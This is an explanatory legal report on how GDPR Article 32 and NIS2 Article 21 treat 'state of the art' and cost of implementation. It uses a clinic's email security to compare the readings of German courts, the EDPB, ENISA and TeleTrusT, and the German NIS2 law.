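# "State of the art" and cost of implementation in GDPR and NIS2 security duties, and what they could mean for frontier AI safeguards

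## What GDPR Article 32 and NIS2 Article 21 require

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016, and Article 21 of the NIS2 Directive, adopted in 2022, set out the EU's two broadest security duties. Both require organisations to choose "appropriate" measures, without giving a fixed list of products to install. Organisations must weigh several factors, including the state of the art, a level of technology that EU security law does not define, and the cost of implementation, which covers the money, staff time and other resources needed to introduce a measure and keep it running. The EU's rules for the most capable AI models now also use the phrase "state of the art", although engineers have had far less time to settle on good practice in that field.

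The GDPR protects people whose personal data organisations collect and use. Personal data is any information that relates to an identifiable person. The GDPR divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how to process the data, and the processor, which processes it on the controller's behalf. NIS2, the EU's second directive on the security of network and information systems, protects the computer systems behind services that people depend on, such as electricity, hospitals and cloud computing.

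A private clinic with 250 employees is a useful test case for both articles. Its staff email test results and referral letters every day to patients and to doctors at other practices. These emails contain health data, one of the "special categories" to which the GDPR gives extra protection. The clinic is the controller, and the outside company that hosts its mailboxes is the processor. Someone may intercept a message, a receptionist may send one to the wrong address, a thief may steal a doctor's password and read years of correspondence, or the mail system may stop working.

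### The two texts side by side

The table sets out the core of each duty, from the official texts of EUR-Lex, the EU's public database of law.

| | GDPR Article 32(1) | NIS2 Article 21(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Controllers and processors | Essential and important entities, the two classes of organisation under NIS2 |
| What they must put in place | "appropriate technical and organisational measures" | "appropriate and proportionate technical, operational and organisational measures" |
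| Result owed | A level of security "appropriate to the risk" | A level of security "appropriate to the risks posed" |
| Technology and money | "the state of the art, the costs of implementation" | "the state-of-the-art", "the cost of implementation" and, where applicable, "relevant European and international standards" |
| Risk to whom or what | "the rights and freedoms of natural persons" | Network and information systems, and the services that depend on them |
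| Further factors | Nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing | Exposure to risk, size of the entity, likelihood and severity of incidents |

The rows on technology and money are nearly identical, but the two laws differ on risk. Under the GDPR, the clinic has to consider harm to its patients, such as discrimination, identity theft, financial loss or damage to reputation (recital 85). Under NIS2, the clinic starts from its own systems. Article 6 of the directive, in the EUR-Lex text, defines risk as the potential for loss or disruption from an incident, expressed as a combination of how large the loss would be and how likely the incident is.

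If the clinic's receptionist emails one patient's HIV result to a stranger, the breach may be about as serious under the GDPR as any caused by a single email. It is also an incident under NIS2, because it compromises the confidentiality of data, but it interrupts no service and affects one person. If an attacker locks the mail system for a week and doctors cannot receive referrals, NIS2 gives that event great weight. The GDPR also covers it, since Article 32 extends to the availability of data, but the clinic would have to assess how the week without referrals affected patients. The same measure can therefore be adequate under one law and too weak under the other.

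NIS2 lists standards alongside the state of the art and cost. Recital 79 gives the example of the ISO/IEC 27000 series of international standards, which includes ISO/IEC 27001, a standard against which organisations can seek certification. Article 32 of the GDPR does not mention standards. More narrowly, Article 32(3) lets an organisation use an approved code of conduct or certification mechanism as one "element" in demonstrating compliance.

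Under NIS2, whether measures are proportionate also depends on the entity's size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents, including their "societal and economic impact". Article 32 does not list size as a factor. Under the GDPR, a small practice with very sensitive files can argue from its costs, but not from its headcount alone. Even under NIS2, size is a weak argument for an organisation that others cannot do without, because recital 82 lists the entity's criticality alongside its size.

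The two laws also differ in the minimum they require. Article 32 gives four examples of measures, including encryption and regular testing of the measures, but introduces them with "inter alia as appropriate", so an organisation can leave one out if it has good reason. Under NIS2, the measures must cover "at least" ten areas, including risk analysis, incident handling, backups, supply chain security, staff training and access control. An organisation covered by NIS2 therefore cannot leave out incident handling altogether. It still has some discretion within the list, since the directive requires encryption and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) only "where appropriate".

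### What "taking into account" does

Both articles require an organisation to put measures in place that bring security to a level appropriate to the risk. The state of the art and the cost of implementation appear in a subordinate clause that begins "taking into account". They help the organisation work out which measures reach that level, but adopting the state of the art is not a separate duty.

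The clinic could buy the most advanced email encryption on the market and still breach Article 32 if untrained staff keep sending letters to the wrong people. It does not breach Article 32 merely because a stronger product exists. But an organisation that has never looked at what protection is available cannot have taken the state of the art into account, as Article 32 requires, even if its old system happens to be decent.

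Article 7 of NIS2, which sets out what governments must put in their national cybersecurity strategies, refers to technologies "aiming to implement state-of-the-art cybersecurity risk-management measures". The state of the art is the aim of public policy there, whereas in Article 21, which binds individual organisations, it is one consideration among several.

The wording leaves the role of cost unclear. Cost might only help an organisation choose among measures that all reach the required level, so that it may take the cheapest. Or it might also lower the required level, so that a very expensive last improvement is no longer due. Recital 83 of the GDPR favours the second reading, because it attaches cost to the "appropriate level of security" and not just to the choice of measure. On either reading, cost is weighed against risk, so an organisation cannot justify omitting a measure by showing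 only that it was expensive.

### What the legislators wrote about cost and burden

EU laws open with numbered recitals, which explain the purpose of the articles and guide their interpretation but create no duties of their own. Recital 83 of the GDPR, which covers security, relates the cost of a measure to the risks involved and the kind of data being protected. For the clinic, the cost of a secure mail system is weighed against the harm a leak of health records would do to patients. The same cost might be disproportionate for a garden centre that emails its opening hours to a list of customers.

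Recital 81 of NIS2 aims to avoid a "disproportionate financial and administrative burden" on the organisations covered, so here taking cost into account protects them. It does this by again calling for security measures proportionate to the risk. Under recital 82, the measures should also reflect the damage an incident would cause to society and the economy. A hospital that serves a whole region can therefore expect to spend more than a business of equal turnover whose failure would inconvenience only its own customers.

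The GDPR also requires controllers to assess the impact of processing in advance when it is likely to put people at high risk, for instance when they process health data on a large scale. Recital 91 excludes the individual physician from that category, but a clinic with 250 staff may not be exempt. If the assessment points to a high risk that the controller cannot reduce by reasonable means, given "available technologies and costs of implementation", then under recital 94 the controller should consult the supervisory authority, the public body that enforces the law, before it starts processing. The authority has up to eight weeks to give written advice, which it can extend by six, and it may prohibit the processing. The legislators therefore accepted that cost can leave some risk in place after the controller has taken measures, but they did not let the controller alone decide that a high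 remaining risk is acceptable.

### Who must comply, and who enforces

Article 32 of the GDPR applies to every controller and processor the regulation covers, whatever its size. This includes organisations outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the Union or monitor their behaviour there. The United Kingdom kept the provision after leaving the EU, and its version, *Article 32 Security of processing*, has the same wording on the state of the art and costs.

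NIS2 is narrower and covers organisations in 18 sectors, from energy, banking and health to food production and waste management, and generally only those that are at least medium-sized. It covers some providers, including telecoms networks, at any size. Larger organisations in the more critical sectors, which include health, are essential entities, and most of the rest are important entities. The size limits come from a 2003 Commission recommendation, under which medium-sized enterprises have fewer than 250 staff. The clinic has exactly 250, so it counts as essential.

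The GDPR is a regulation, so it applies directly. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to turn it into national law, and Article 5 allows stricter national rules. According to Mondaq's *Development Of Digital Legislation In Europe*, Belgium passed its law in April 2024, Luxembourg in May 2026 and the Netherlands in July 2026, and the three laws extend the directive's scope in materially different ways. A group with clinics in all three countries would have to check each national law.

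The clinic answers to a data protection authority under the GDPR and to a cybersecurity authority under NIS2, though some countries may split the cybersecurity role among several bodies. The cybersecurity authority can inspect essential entities without evidence of non-compliance, including through random checks. It acts on important entities once it has evidence or an indication of non-compliance. NIS2 requires countries to set maximum fines of at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for essential entities, whichever is higher, and at least €7 million or 1.4% for important ones. If a single failure breaches both laws and the data protection authority has already fined the clinic, the cybersecurity authority may not fine it again for the same conduct, but can still order it to fix the problem.

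The GDPR is under revision. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (21 October 2026) announced the member states' negotiating position. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* lists changes on pseudonymisation, research, cookies and incident reporting, among others. The security duty in Article 32 is not on that list. Talks with the European Parliament had not yet begun.

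### Showing the reasoning

The law prescribes a process of weighing more than a result that an outsider could check against a list, so it matters who has to prove that the weighing took place. Under the GDPR, the controller does. Article 5(1)(f) makes appropriate security a basic principle of data protection, and Article 5(2) makes the controller responsible for the basic principles and requires it to be able to "demonstrate compliance". Article 24 repeats this duty for measures in general and requires the controller to review and update them where necessary. A decision that was sound when the clinic bought its mail system can become outdated while the system is still in use.

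In practice this calls for a written record made at the time of the decision. For its email, the clinic would want to record the risks it considered, the measures it compared and their costs, why it chose one and rejected another, and when it will review the decision. The GDPR does not prescribe this form of record, but a controller without one has to reconstruct its reasons after a leak, when they will look least convincing.

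Article 30 also requires a record of processing activities, including a general description of the security measures where possible. It exempts some organisations with fewer than 250 employees. The clinic is one person over that limit, and it would not qualify anyway because it routinely handles health data. The threshold may change. The Brussels Times' *EU deal to expand small business support to mid-sized firms* reports that lawmakers agreed to extend some small-business relief to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees.

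NIS2's supervision rules have much the same effect as the GDPR's accountability principle, although NIS2 states no such general principle. Authorities can demand documented cybersecurity policies and evidence that the organisation carries them out, such as audit results. Article 20 also requires the management body to approve and oversee the measures, and its members can be liable for infringements. The clinic's directors therefore need to understand the reasoning behind the measures well enough to approve them.

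### Two terms without a definition

Article 4 of the GDPR defines 26 terms and Article 6 of NIS2 defines 41, but neither defines "state of the art" or "cost of implementation".

Leaving "state of the art" and cost undefined makes sense for laws that have to outlast the technology of their day. Recital 15 of the GDPR calls for protection that is technologically neutral and does not depend on the techniques used. Article 25 of NIS2 likewise requires governments to encourage standards without favouring a particular type of technology. If legislators had written the best available version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts much email in transit, into Article 32 in 2016, they would have chosen version 1.2, and engineers published version 1.3 two years later. Cost is just as hard to define, because prices fall and the same product may be a minor expense for a bank and a serious one for a clinic.

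This flexibility leaves organisations uncertain, because they must decide first and defend their decision later. NIS2 reduces this uncertainty for some sectors. Article 21(5) requires the Commission to set technical requirements for cloud providers, data centres and several other digital services in implementing acts, which it can amend more easily than the directive. The Commission does not have to do so for clinics.

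The GDPR does not define "state of the art". Article 17, on the erasure of data, refers to "available technology", whereas Article 32 refers to "state of the art". If the difference is deliberate, "state of the art" means something other than whatever is on sale, though it could be read as setting either a higher or a lower bar.

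## What level of technology "state of the art" refers to

"State of the art" could mean the newest technique researchers have described, the best product on sale, or the methods most competent organisations already use. The meaning determines how widely an organisation has to look before it chooses a measure, and how soon an old system becomes hard to justify. The GDPR and NIS2 don't define the phrase, so organisations work with interpretations from a German court, two EU bodies and legal commentaries. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models does define it.

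The clinic's email shows how far apart these readings are. Suppose the clinic has four options for protecting test results:

- Transport encryption protects a message while it travels between mail servers. Most clinics use it.
- Content encryption scrambles the message itself, so that only the recipient can open it. Vendors have sold it for years and it has held up well, but few clinics use it.
- A new product, which one vendor launched last month, promises stronger protection than either. It has almost no track record.
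- A research team has published a design that looks better still, but nobody sells it.

### Three levels in German law

According to an article from DVGW, the German gas and water association, the legal literature mentions about forty formulas that German rules use to refer to technical progress, including the generally accepted rules of architecture and "new" established scientific findings. Germany's highest court reduced these to a "three-level theory", according to the article.

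In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court considered a nearby farm owner's challenge to the December 1972 construction permit for a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could grant a licence only if the operator took every necessary precaution in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology. The regional administrative court thought that parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous technology, and it referred the question to the Constitutional Court, which upheld the Act. In the Constitutional Court's view, rigid safety rules would hold back technical development and make people less safe. It accepted that vague terms leave authorities and judges to fill in what parliament left out.

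The court described three formulas that a legislature can choose from. One refers to the generally accepted rules of technology. An authority or judge then only has to find out what most practitioners in the field think, which is fairly easy to prove. But the law lags behind technology, because a new method does not count until most of the profession accepts it. The clinic would meet this level with transport encryption. An industry standard or statements from a few experienced mail administrators might be enough to prove it.

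A law can instead refer to the state of the art. A method then needs neither general recognition nor confirmation in practice, so a better method counts sooner. The court acknowledged that this makes the facts harder to establish. A judge can no longer rely on majority opinion and has to decide whether the method works, perhaps when experts disagree. To show that content encryption is state of the art, the clinic or its opponent would need evidence such as security tests and audits, and the number of clinics that use it would matter much less.

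The strictest formula, used in the Atomic Energy Act, is "the state of science and technology." It ties the required precautions to current scientific knowledge, so an authority has to follow the research itself. If this level applied to email, the clinic would have to take the published design into account even though it could not buy it. The court linked the strict formula to the danger of nuclear power and held that the more serious the possible harm, the less likely an accident must be. But it allowed authorities to license a plant even when they could not rule out future damage with absolute certainty.

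The ruling is a limited guide to the GDPR. The dispute was about the strictest of the three levels, and the court described the state of the art mainly by what it does not require. A German court also cannot fix the meaning of a term in EU law, which must mean the same in every member state. The three levels matter for the GDPR mostly because European data protection authorities have adopted them.

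### The data protection authorities' reading

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) treat the state of the art as something that changes over time. Controllers must take account of "current progress in technology that is available in the market", so they have to know what exists, follow how it changes, and update their measures.

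Content encryption passes the market test, but the research design does not. The month-old product may also pass, because the guidelines do not specify how long a technology must have been on sale.

A footnote in the guidelines suggests that the Kalkar ruling may supply a method for defining "state of the art" objectively. It places the state of the art between scientific knowledge and research on one side and the generally accepted rules of technology on the other, then defines it as what is on the market and "most effective in achieving the objectives identified". Taken literally, this definition would cover only the best product for each purpose. The main text is milder. It asks controllers to keep up with the market but does not say they must use the best product available.

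The EDPB also applies the concept to organisational measures, such as internal policies, up-to-date staff training and rules on who is responsible for IT security, reasoning that poor organisation can weaken a good technology or make it useless. A training course that predates the clinic's move to cloud email can therefore be out of date, just as an old encryption protocol can. The market test is less help here, because the most effective way of handling referral letters is not sold as a product. The clinic would have to compare its practices with those of similar organisations and with published guidance.

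The guidelines interpret Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. Organisations also use them for Article 32, with good reason. Both articles list the state of the art as a factor to consider. The EDPB notes that Article 32 uses the phrase for security measures and that Article 25 extends "this benchmark" to all measures, which implies that the benchmark is the same. It also describes a single risk-based approach across several articles, including these two. The authorities that adopted the guidelines also decide cases under Article 32.

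But the guidelines do not bind the courts. They also focus on controllers, whereas Article 32 binds processors too. The EDPB expressly extends its interpretation to the equivalent design rules for law enforcement and for the EU's own institutions, but not to Article 32.

### ENISA and the commentaries

The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, uses wording that sounds much more demanding. In its 2018 guide for small and medium-sized organisations, *Reinforcing trust and security in the area of electronic communications*, the state of the art relates to "the most recent stage of technological development", with the newest possible features. On its own, this would make the newest product on the market the benchmark, which would change with each new release.

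Under ENISA's definition, solutions must also be applicable in practice, so an organisation's budget and staff limit what it has to adopt. The clinic would start with the newest product and work down, recording why it could not adopt each option it rejected. The EDPB gives cost a narrower role and does not accept it as a reason to leave data protection out.

A weakness of this definition is that the newest product is not always the safest, since new features can make a product easier to attack. ENISA also applies a different test, asking what "highest possible level of protection" a specific technology can offer.

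The rest of ENISA's guide follows neither test closely. It presents "well-established" practices, sorted by risk, and states that it does not prescribe the state of the art. ENISA recommends that every organisation have at least a username and password for each user. From medium risk upwards, it recommends storing passwords only in hashed form, which is hard to reverse. It recommends two-factor authentication only at high risk. None of these measures was new in 2018. ENISA defined the phrase by novelty, but its examples are ordinary good practice, and for a small organisation they are the better guide to what the agency expected.

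Legal commentaries on the GDPR take a middle position. *An Economic Analysis of Appropriateness under Article 32 GDPR* (Selzer, Woods and Böhme, 2021) draws on them to define "state of the art" before working out the cost of such measures. A measure qualifies if it rests on proven knowledge, reflects an advanced stage of technical development, works in practice, and is mature and available. It does not need to be established in practice. Under this definition, content encryption qualifies even though few clinics use it, but the month-old product does not because it is not yet mature.

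Selzer and colleagues also give the state of the art a different function than ENISA does. They use it to limit the choice to proven measures, and they consider cost separately. The clinic would not have to explain why it cannot afford the month-old product, because that product would not be among the proven measures.

They concede that organisations will still find it hard to tell whether a measure qualifies. They drew on published recommendations for their own list, including those of ENISA and of TeleTrusT, a German IT security association with a method for rating measures. The list contains several measures for the same purpose, which suits a law that lets organisations choose. If the EDPB's footnote means that only the most effective product qualifies, organisations have much less choice.

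### Where the readings disagree

The table shows the most advanced of the clinic's four options that each reading would count.

| Reading | What decides | Most advanced option that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | Majority opinion among practitioners | Transport encryption |
| State of the art, as the Federal Constitutional Court described it | Technical merit, without general recognition or confirmation in practice | Content encryption, possibly the new product |
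| State of science and technology | Current scientific knowledge | The research design |
| EDPB | Available on the market and, in the footnote, most effective | Content encryption, or the new product if it is more effective |
| ENISA's definition | Most recent stage of development, limited by cost | The new product |
| Selzer and colleagues | Proven, mature and available | Content encryption |

The GDPR does not require the clinic to follow the research design, because only the "state of science and technology" standard covers such designs, and neither the GDPR nor NIS2 uses it. The new product is a harder case. The court's and the EDPB's readings allow it to count as state of the art, and ENISA's definition favours counting it. But the EDPB also expects controllers to show that their measures are effective, for example with measurable indicators or expert assessments, and the clinic can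 hardly do that for a product that nobody has yet tried to break. In practice, the EDPB's reading is therefore close to that of Selzer and colleagues, and the clinic could reasonably note the new product and reconsider it at its next review.

Common practice alone does not make a measure state of the art under any of these readings, although ENISA's examples suggest that it can. An entire sector can fall behind. If every clinic in a region sent HIV results with transport encryption alone, that would be little evidence of what protection was available. Other clinics' practice is still useful evidence that a measure works and that organisations of that size can run it.

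A common measure can also be state of the art. Selzer and colleagues include transport encryption in their list for low-risk processing and add content encryption for high-risk processing. This classification comes from the recommendations they consulted and has no legal force. But health data are hard to describe as low-risk, so the clinic would need a good reason to use only transport encryption.

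Under these readings, a measure can stop being state of the art even if the organisation changes nothing. ENISA gives the example of DES, 3DES and SHA-1, cryptographic algorithms that were once standard but that researchers have since shown to be flawed or weak. A clinic that installed 3DES when experts still recommended it, and never replaced it, would now have weak encryption. ENISA adds that quantum computers may one day break more of today's algorithms. The EDPB warns that a controller who fails to keep up with such changes may no longer comply with Article 25.

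A measure can also stop being state of the art because something better comes along, and the readings differ on when this happens. Under the EDPB's footnote, content encryption would drop out as soon as a more effective product reached the market, even if nobody had found a flaw in it. Under the definition from the commentaries, it would stay for as long as it counted as advanced, and a newer rival would first have to mature. The generally accepted rules of technology change slowest, since most practitioners have to change their minds first. The clinic therefore needs to date the "state of the art" assessment in its records and list the events that would prompt a new one, such as a published attack on the encryption it uses.

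### Germany's NIS2 law

Germany's NIS2 law uses the phrase to set a stricter duty than the directive does. The government's bill (Bundestag, *Drucksache 21/1501*) put the security duty in section 30 of the revised act on the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the country's cybersecurity authority. Parliament adopted the bill on 13 November 2025, and the amendments in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie und zur Regelung wesentlicher Grundzüge des Informationssicherheitsmanagements* (2025) left section 30 unchanged. A client note by the law firm SZA (2026) cites the law as number 301 in the 2025 Federal Law Gazette.

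Article 21 of the directive applies the phrase "taking into account" to the state of the art, standards and cost alike. The German law treats them separately. Measures should comply with the state of the art ("sollen den Stand der Technik einhalten") and, as in the directive, take relevant European and international standards into account. They must ("müssen") follow an approach that covers all types of hazard. Cost appears in a separate paragraph, as one factor in whether measures are proportionate, alongside the size and risk factors that the directive also lists.

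In German statutes, "sollen" usually creates a duty that allows exceptions in unusual cases, while "müssen" allows none. Under the directive, a clinic can consider the state of the art and then explain why something less is appropriate. Under the German law, the clinic is expected to meet the state of the art and needs a reason to depart from it.

The difference may be smaller than the verbs suggest, because only proportionate measures have to comply with the state of the art. On one reading, proportionality determines whether a clinic needs content encryption, and the state of the art determines how good the encryption must be once the clinic uses it. A small entity could then leave out an expensive measure, but could not use an obsolete version of a cheaper one.

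Some lawyers describe the duty more strictly. *Strengere Vorgaben an die IT-Sicherheit*, a client note from another law firm, Luther, says that organisations must take measures that match the state of the art. This drops the flexibility of "sollen" and is hard to reconcile with a sentence in which the legislators used "sollen" for the state of the art and "müssen" for something else. It makes sense as cautious advice, because the law penalises entities that fail to take the measures section 30 requires, or take them incorrectly, incompletely or late, and separately penalises failure to document compliance. A clinic that departs from the state of the art without recording why could be fined on both grounds.

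The law also requires operators of critical facilities to use systems that detect attacks automatically. These systems should comply with the state of the art too. The effort should not be out of proportion to the consequences if the facility failed, so it is weighed against the damage to the public service, regardless of the operator's size.

A clinic in Germany therefore has to meet two standards for the same mail system. The GDPR requires the clinic to take the state of the art into account, while the national NIS2 law requires it to comply with the state of the art. The simplest approach is to assess the system once, against the stricter NIS2 wording, and to record reasons for any departure, making sure they would also hold under the GDPR.

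The law gives organisations some help in working out the state of the art. The BSI must regularly review its baseline standards for the federal administration and develop them in line with the state of the art, and federal bodies that meet them generally satisfy section 30. The clinic has no ready-made standards of this kind, but section 30 allows essential entities and their trade associations to propose security standards for their sector, which the BSI can then recognise as suitable.

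## Rating a particular measure

An organisation that has decided what "state of the art" means still has to judge whether a particular measure meets it. TeleTrusT, the German IT security association, publishes a method for this. It set up a task force in 2015, after Germany's IT Security Act required operators of critical infrastructure to follow the state of the art without defining the term. The task force published its first guideline in 2016, and ENISA has co-published the English version since 2019.

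The guideline has no legal force, but organisations use it widely. Clyde & Co's *Recalibrating IT security* (2025), a law firm's review of the newest edition, reports that the guideline often comes up in audits, procurement and supervisory assessments. The firm expects authorities and courts to rely on guidance like this when judging measures under Article 32.

TeleTrusT (2023) defines the state of the art as the best performance of a security measure available on the market for achieving the legal security objective, which is close to the definition in the EDPB's footnote. But the task force rates a measure by how far experts recognise it and how well it has proved itself in practice, not by its performance. These two criteria also separate the three levels of the Kalkar ruling.

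### The procedure

TeleTrusT's method has five steps:

1. Describe the measure: the threats it counters, how it works, and the security objectives it serves, such as confidentiality or availability.
2. Answer a set of simple questions about how far experts recognise it.
3. Answer a similar set about how well it has proved itself in practice.
4. Convert the answers into points and average them.
5. Plot the result on a chart, with recognition on the vertical axis and proof in practice on the horizontal axis.

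Each question has three answers, which correspond to the three levels of technology. Respondents must give a reason for each choice. No single answer decides the level, because each question covers only part of the subject. The English edition abbreviates "subject-matter experts" to "SME", which is easy to misread as small and medium-sized enterprises.

A vertical line on the chart marks the moment a measure enters the market. A measure to the left of the line belongs to science and research, however highly experts rate it. Once vendors sell it, it crosses the line and becomes state of the art. As vendors standardise the measure and more organisations adopt it, it moves towards the upper right corner, where the generally accepted rules of technology are. TeleTrusT concedes that it is hard to say exactly where the state of the art ends and the accepted rules begin. Measures at the bottom of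 the chart have little recognition among experts or have lost it, for example because attackers have broken them or the manufacturer has stopped supporting them. TeleTrusT advises organisations to stop using measures that have lost recognition.

A measure that scores high on both scales has therefore become an accepted rule and is no longer state of the art. TeleTrusT considers such measures sufficient to meet the legal objectives, but warns that more advanced ones may replace them. A German clinic should not rely too heavily on that assessment, because under the national NIS2 law its measures should comply with the state of the art. If one of them scores high on both scales, the clinic should check whether a more advanced measure would be proportionate.

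Security experts first rate each new or revised chapter anonymously on an online platform, and then a panel of the task force discusses the results and agrees on a rating. If the panel rejects a chapter, it gives the author its reasons, and the author can revise and resubmit it.

### An established measure and a newer one

Multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity to the password, would protect the clinic against a thief who has stolen a doctor's password. Experts clearly recognise the measure. TeleTrusT puts it first in its list of advanced methods for secure systems, and NIS2 mentions it by name. It also has a long record in practice, and two-factor authentication was already on TeleTrusT's list in the 2018 edition.

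UNINET, a consultancy that belongs to the task force, still rates multi-factor authentication as state of the art in its slides *TeleTrusT Handreichung Stand der Technik zur Umsetzung zukunftsfähiger Sicherheitskonzepte* (2025), although answers like these might suggest that it belongs among the generally accepted rules. One likely explanation is that vendors keep improving it. TeleTrusT observes that new versions of a technical product often mark the difference between the two levels.

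The rating covers a whole category of products that differ in strength. TeleTrusT lists both one-time passwords and FIDO tokens, which prove the user's identity cryptographically, as possible second factors. A thief can trick a doctor into typing a one-time password into a fake login page, but this does not work with a FIDO token. If the clinic bought an old system based on one-time passwords, it could not rely on the rating alone.

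UNINET contrasts this with post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers), which it rates as "not (yet)" state of the art. UNINET constructed the example for teaching, so it is not an official TeleTrusT rating, but it shows that the method treats recognition separately from market entry. Experts may recognise a measure long before anyone can buy it, so a research measure can sit at any height on the chart, and even the highest recognition score would not move it across the market-entry line.

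Endpoint detection and response, software that watches laptops and servers for signs of an attack, is a newer measure that can qualify. It had no chapter of its own in the 2018 edition but had one by 2023, and UNINET's slides rate it as state of the art.

### Rating the clinic's email

TeleTrusT advises companies to adapt the method to their own circumstances, compare their measures with the alternatives and document the result. They have to regularly repeat the comparison with what is on the market, because rating a measure once and then installing patches is not enough.

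The clinic could write its own questions for its four email options and set its own points for the answers. In the example below, an answer typical of research gets one point, one typical of the state of the art gets two, and one typical of the accepted rules gets three. The example assumes that reviewers have praised the research design and that a standards body is drafting a specification for it.

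| The clinic's question | Transport encryption | Content encryption | Month-old product | Research design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do independent experts recommend it? | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Does a published standard describe it? | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Has it stood up to outside review? | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **Recognition (average)** | **3.0** | **2.7** | **1.0** | **2.7** |
| How long has it been on sale? | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
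| How many similar organisations use it? | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has it held up in daily use? | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Proof in practice (average)** | **3.0** | **2.0** | **1.3** | **1.0** |
| Result | Accepted rules | State of the art | On sale, but hardly recognised | Science and research |

Content encryption and the research design score equally on recognition, but only content encryption is state of the art, because only it is on sale and in use.

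The month-old product is harder to place because TeleTrusT's criteria conflict. Under its description of the chart, a measure becomes state of the art when it enters the market, but its general criteria for products also require reliable operation and successful testing in practice. The month-old product meets only the market-entry requirement. It also has almost no recognition, which would put it near the bottom of the chart and is another reason for the clinic to wait until its next review.

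Transport encryption scores highest but protects the messages least, because it leaves test results readable on the mail servers at either end. The method rates how mature a measure is, and TeleTrusT assumes that each measure suits its purpose, so the clinic first has to decide whether a measure would solve its problem. If the clinic wants to stop staff at the mail provider from reading HIV results, it can rule out transport encryption without scoring it.

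### The 2025 edition

TeleTrusT published its latest edition in German in June 2025. Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide ‘State of the Art in IT Security’* (2025) announced English and Dutch versions that October. The method seems to have stayed the same since TeleTrusT (2018), which classified measures by "recognition by experts" and "proof in practice". According to CyberCompare's *Marktkommentar #33*, a newsletter by a company that belongs to TeleTrusT, the 2025 edition still uses these two scales.

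The catalogue of measures has changed more. It had 20 chapters on technical measures in 2018 and 30 in 2023. In the 2025 edition, Clyde & Co points to several newer subjects:

- Zero trust, a design in which no user or device is trusted by default, so the system checks each one before granting access.
- Platforms that combine several kinds of protection for cloud services.
- Controls for AI systems, for example against model poisoning, in which attackers corrupt a model, and prompt injection, in which they slip instructions into its input.
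- Business continuity and crisis management, which cover how an organisation keeps working during an attack.

UNINET's slides, from two months before publication, also listed planned chapters on asset management and incident management, and a comparison with ISO/IEC 27001. The continuity material is probably the most useful for the clinic, because it is relevant to a week without email.

Some of the changes are only in emphasis. Clyde & Co also mentions confidential computing, which protects data while a processor is working on them, and web application firewalls, but the 2023 edition already had chapters on confidential computing and on protecting web applications. An organisation that used the 2023 edition can therefore concentrate on the new subjects.

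TeleTrusT aims to publish a new edition every two years, with smaller revisions in between. The clinic should record which edition it used and in which language, since a translation can come out months after the German text.

### ENISA's risk levels

ENISA's guidelines for small and medium-sized organisations recommend measures according to the level of risk, judged by what could happen to people if the organisation's security failed. TeleTrusT instead assesses how mature a measure is.

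The organisation first describes which personal data it uses, why and where it uses them, and who receives them. It then rates the harm that a breach would cause as low, medium, high or very high. ENISA says this judgement can only be qualitative, because organisations and their data differ so much. Next, the organisation considers possible threats and how likely they are. It combines harm and likelihood into a level of risk and picks measures from ENISA's list for that level. The list covers areas such as access control, logging, incident handling and mobile devices.

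At the medium level of harm, people suffer significant inconveniences, such as extra costs, stress or minor physical ailments, that they can overcome with some difficulty. A patient whose HIV result reached an employer could suffer far worse, so the clinic would rate the harm as high or very high. If the clinic also found an attack reasonably likely, its risk would probably be high, and ENISA recommends two-factor authentication at that level. A garden centre with a mailing list would probably be at low risk, where ENISA does not recommend two-factor authentication. On TeleTrusT's chart, multi-factor authentication has the same rating for both organisations.

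The clinic can use both methods. ENISA's risk levels help it decide whether it needs a second factor at all, and TeleTrusT's rating helps it avoid an outdated one. ENISA's approach also keeps organisations from buying a measure their data do not call for just because it is advanced, which is an easy mistake to make with TeleTrusT's catalogue.

But ENISA's recommendations date from 2018 and are ageing. NIS2 now requires multi-factor authentication where appropriate, so a medium-risk organisation covered by NIS2 would have a weak defence if it left this out and cited only ENISA's list. ENISA's risk levels are also based on harm to individuals, so they suit the GDPR better than NIS2.

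### Weaknesses of the ratings

Most contributors to the 2023 edition worked for companies that sell, test or advise on security products. Two came from CrowdStrike, which sells endpoint detection software, and one from Hornetsecurity, which sells email security. The current member list, TeleTrusT's *Task Force "State of the art (in IT security)"*, includes the software companies CrowdStrike, G DATA and genua, along with lawyers, auditors and a professor. It includes no hospital, energy supplier or supervisory authority.

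TeleTrusT's procedures make it hard for one company to promote its own product. The task force rates types of technology rather than products, the first round of rating is anonymous, and the public can comment on the guideline when TeleTrusT updates it. These rules do less to counter the companies' shared interest in selling more security. CyberCompare notes that some recommendations, such as monitoring the dark web, go well beyond what cyber insurers usually ask for and beyond the controls in ISO/IEC 27002, the catalogue that accompanies ISO/IEC 27001. New attack methods could also explain this, so it does not prove that the task force is biased. Still, the clinic has good reason to treat a rating as evidence that a measure is mature, and to decide for itself whether it needs the measure.

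The scores can also seem more exact than they are. In the clinic's table, one assessor might compare the clinic with other clinics, find that few use content encryption, and give the measure one point. Another might compare it with large hospitals, find that many use content encryption, and give the measure three. The second score would raise the average for practice from 2.0 to 2.7 and push content encryption towards the accepted rules, although the technology is the same. Averaging also hides disagreement. If half the experts trust a measure fully and the other half think it is broken, the average looks the same as if they had all found it fairly good.

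TeleTrusT says every choice needs a written reason, so that readers can dispute the reason and do not have to accept the number. Some official processes offer less. When Germany's BSI approved its first sector standard, for water companies, in 2017, TeleTrusT complained that nobody could tell which criteria the sector had used to choose the standard or the BSI had used to approve it. The clinic should keep the reasons with the scores in its records and note where its assessors disagreed.

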